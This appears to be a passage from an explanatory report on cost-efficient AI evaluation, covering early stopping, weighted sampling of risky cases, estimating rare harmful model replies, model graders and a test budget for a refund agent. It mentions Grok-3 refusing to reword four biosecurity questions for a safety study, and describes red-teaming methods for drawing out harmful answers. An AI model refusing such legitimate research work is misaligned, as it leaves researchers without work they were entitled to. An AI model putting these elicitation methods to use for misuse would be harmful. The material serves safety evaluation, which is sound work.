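Testers usually decide in advance how often to run each case, and keep going even when the answer is already clear. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, a free tool from AISI that checks the results as they arrive. By default, it stops testing when the range that should contain the true score with 97% probability is less than 5 percentage points wide. It also stops when that range has almost stopped shrinking, since further runs would add little.

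Pilditch tried the tool in nine settings, each with about 200 questions and ten repeats. It would have skipped between 57% and 97% of the planned runs, while changing the score by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 at most. The savings were largest for scores on a continuous scale, which carry more information than a pass or fail. All nine settings used exam questions or writing tasks, and the ten repeats left many runs that could be skipped. AISI's *Optimal stopping* acknowledges that tests with fewer planned runs may save less, but notes that skipping even a few long runs can be worthwhile. It suggests that testers first run the full test while the tool reports what it would have skipped.

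Early stopping is riskiest when the event of interest is rare, so when a model's estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop delays the stop by treating the range as five times its actual width. None of the nine settings triggered this safeguard. Pilditch tested it separately on simulated data with a true success rate of 0.65%. Without the safeguard, optstop stopped after 120 runs and estimated 2.7%. With it, optstop stopped after 910 runs and estimated 0.8%. But in that simulation the safeguard applied to any estimate below 10%, and an early estimate of 2.7% might not have triggered it under the default limit of 1%.

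The safeguard also covers only the low end of the scale. If the shop scores a correct refund as 1 and a wrong one as 0, an agent that errs once in 1,000 conversations looks nearly perfect, and the tool will stop early. To prevent this, the engineers would have to reverse the scores, so that a wrong refund counts as 1. Even then, a target of half a point either way is far too coarse for a failure that occurs once in 100,000 runs.

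### Looking where failures are likely

Testers can find more failures per run by oversampling risky cases, and then correct for having done so. The shop's agent mostly pays wrong refunds when a customer mentions two orders. Suppose a simple search finds 4,000 such conversations among last month's 50,000. The engineers replay 500 of them and 500 of the other 46,000:

| Group | Conversations | Replayed | Each one stands for | Wrong refunds found | Estimated total |
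|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two orders | 4,000 | 500 | 8 | 48 | 384 |
| All others | 46,000 | 500 | 92 | 0 | 0 |

The weighted estimate is 384 wrong refunds in 50,000 conversations, or 0.77%. Without the weights, the engineers would have reported 48 in 1,000, or 4.8%. If the true rate is 0.8%, these 1,000 replays give an estimate about as precise as 4,700 random ones would.

Despite the zero in the second row, there could still be as many as 276 wrong refunds, because by the rule of three, 500 conversations without a failure rule out only failure rates above 0.6%. If the engineers had replayed none of these conversations, no weight could have corrected for the omission.

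Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply the same idea to a model's replies. They alter a model's internal signals to make an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more readily. They sample replies from that version and weight each harmful one by how likely the real model was to write it:

estimated risk = average of (1 if harmful, otherwise 0) × (probability under the real model / probability under the unsafe version)

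Suppose 50 of 500 replies are harmful, and the real model is a thousandth as likely to write each of them as the model that wrote them. The real model's estimated rate of harmful replies is then 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. Direct sampling would need 10,000 replies, on average, to produce one harmful reply. In the study, the weighted estimates matched those from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

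Rare harmful replies are worth measuring. When researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, 313 harmful questions once each, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. After 10,000 tries per question, it had given a harmful answer to 74% of them at least once.

The correction fails if the unsafe version almost never writes the kind of harmful reply that the real model occasionally writes, because the sample then contains none and the estimate is too low. Searching for dangerous inputs can fail in the same way. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that for the rarest outputs such a search often finds no trigger, so the estimate drops to zero.

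Angell and colleagues' method also requires the model's weights, which outside evaluators seldom get, and they tested only small models that answer a single message without reasoning first. The estimated risk can also depend heavily on wording, so a precise estimate for one wording is a poor guide to what users will see. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, rewording raised Phi-4's estimated risk from about one in a million to 19%.

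Another approach is to extrapolate from the worst cases in a small test, as Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) do in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They estimate how likely each question is to draw out a harmful answer and how quickly that risk rises towards the worst questions. Suppose that among 1,000 questions, the tenth worst draws out a harmful answer once in 10^5 tries and the worst once in 10^3. Moving from the top 1% to the top 0.1% multiplies the exponent by 0.6, from 5 to 3. If the pattern continues, two more tenfold steps reduce it to 1.8 and then to about 1.1, so the worst of 100,000 questions should draw out a harmful answer about 8% of the time. This example uses only two questions, while the actual method fits a line through the ten worst.

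When the researchers used 900 questions to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all the settings they tried, 72% did. For misuse, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other answers that give the same help. The forecasts also assume that real questions resemble the test questions. Attackers who learn from each refusal break that assumption, and the researchers didn't test how much this matters. They suggest running the forecasts on live traffic, which would reduce the problem.

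*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to search closed models in stages. At each stage, the researchers keep the prompts with the worst results and create variations on them. If they keep the worst tenth each time, three stages reach events with a probability of 1 in 1,000, using as few as 200 evaluations. But they measured only overlong and repetitive replies and used artificial prompts, so they warn against reading the results as rates in real use.

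### Models as writers and graders

Tools such as Petri use models to play the user and judge the result, and models can also write the scenarios. This saves a great deal of labour, but any blind spot in the model carries over into the test. When Angell and colleagues used xAI's Grok-3 to reword their harmful questions, it refused four about biosecurity, one of the most dangerous areas, and they had to leave those four out of that part of the study.

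Adding a second model as a grader helps only if it makes different mistakes. Two graders that each miss 20% of failures will together miss 4% if their errors are independent, but 20% if they miss the same ones. Models from different companies may differ more, but they can still share errors. Testers can check by mixing known failures into the records and counting how many the graders catch.

A person can also correct a cheap grader without reading every record. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the cheap grader scores every record and a better one, such as an expert, scores a random sample. The difference between their scores on the sample is used to correct the overall average. The method stops helping if the cheap grader is wrong too often. For yes-or-no grades on rare failures, the paper's formula puts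 that limit roughly where the two graders disagree as often as the failure occurs. The shop's agent fails in 0.8% of conversations, so even a grader that is right 99% of the time would not help. In a second version of the method, the expert checks more of the records where the cheap grader is likely to be wrong. For the shop, those would mostly be among the records the cheap grader flags.

### Sharing tests and their costs

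Several organisations often pay for the same test. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes a developer, a university group, an auditor and a journalist who run overlapping tests and each publish a single score that nobody else can build on. As a remedy, it proposes Every Eval Ever, a common format for results with software that converts records from popular testing tools, including AISI's open-source Inspect. According to Inspect's *Early Stopping*, the tool also records which runs a stopping rule skipped, so others can check the decision.

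The article argues that using each expensive result twice would save more than every compression technique combined. That looks too optimistic, since reuse would halve the cost and the agent filter already saves about that much. Old results also may not apply to a new scaffold, and published test cases can end up in training data. An auditor who relies on the developer's own runs hasn't checked them independently.

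Sharing could save more on tests with human participants. In the $1.9 million biology trial, about half of the 153 participants worked without AI as a comparison group. Five developers running separate trials of that size would need 765 people. A joint trial with one comparison group would need about 460, or 40% fewer. Small companies could also share a public test facility. The EU's regulatory sandboxes and Singapore's pilot are steps toward this, but each product would still need to be tested with its own rules and customers.

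Public and charitable money can also pay for methods anyone can use. AISI funded optstop, and Angell and colleagues list an AISI grant and the AI Safety Fund among their sources of support. Their code is also public.

Who pays for a test also affects how much people can trust the result. An evaluator that depends on a developer's fees has a reason to soften bad news, even if nobody asks it to. AVERI took no payment for its test of Google's model, and METR disclosed that OpenAI could review its GPT-5.6 Sol report before publication. Refusing fees and disclosing review terms both help, but a developer can still deny access to an evaluator it dislikes. A common fund could collect money from all developers and assign the evaluators, and it would protect evaluators better if developers also had to give access to whomever the fund assigned.

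### A plan for $10,000

The refund shop should begin with protections that cost almost nothing. Ordinary code can refuse to refund the same order twice and enforce the €200 limit described earlier. The engineers then test what these protections don't cover. The plan below assumes 12 cents for a conversation and its automatic grading, $150 an hour for skilled work and two minutes to check a record or payment:

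| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Spend two days writing 50 stress scenarios | $2,400 |
| Run each scenario 20 times | $120 |
| Have one person attack the agent for a day | $1,200 |
| Replay 5,000 logged conversations | $600 |
| Have a person check 300 of the records | $1,500 |
| Spend a day on fixes, then repeat all 6,000 runs | $1,920 |
| Check about 450 payments during a limited release | $2,260 |

The stress scenarios come first because they cover the most expensive mistakes, including a crash in the middle of a payment. Each scenario runs 20 times, so a trick that works 15% of the time has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once. The attacker then looks for tricks the engineers didn't think of.

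For the replay, the engineers take 1,000 conversations that mention two orders and 4,000 that don't, and weight the results. If the 4,000 contain no wrong refunds, the shop can expect fewer than about 35 a month from conversations of that kind, provided the grader misses none. The person checking the records reads everything the grader flagged, then a random sample of the rest.

About 86% of the budget pays for people. One pass through the shop's 300-request benchmark costs about $36, so compressing it or stopping it early would save very little. A frontier developer running long agent tasks has much more to gain from those methods.

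The shop uses a limited release, like the month-long trial described earlier, to look for the rarest failures and see how customers react to the new agent. Releasing it to 2% of customers produces about 1,000 conversations. Even 450 correct payments in a row would rule out only an error rate above 0.7%, so the shop should expand in stages and keep checking a random sample. It also needs an alarm for a sudden rise in refunds, because somebody may post a successful trick online. The engineers should decide beforehand what would make them pause the agent, and who can pause it at the weekend.
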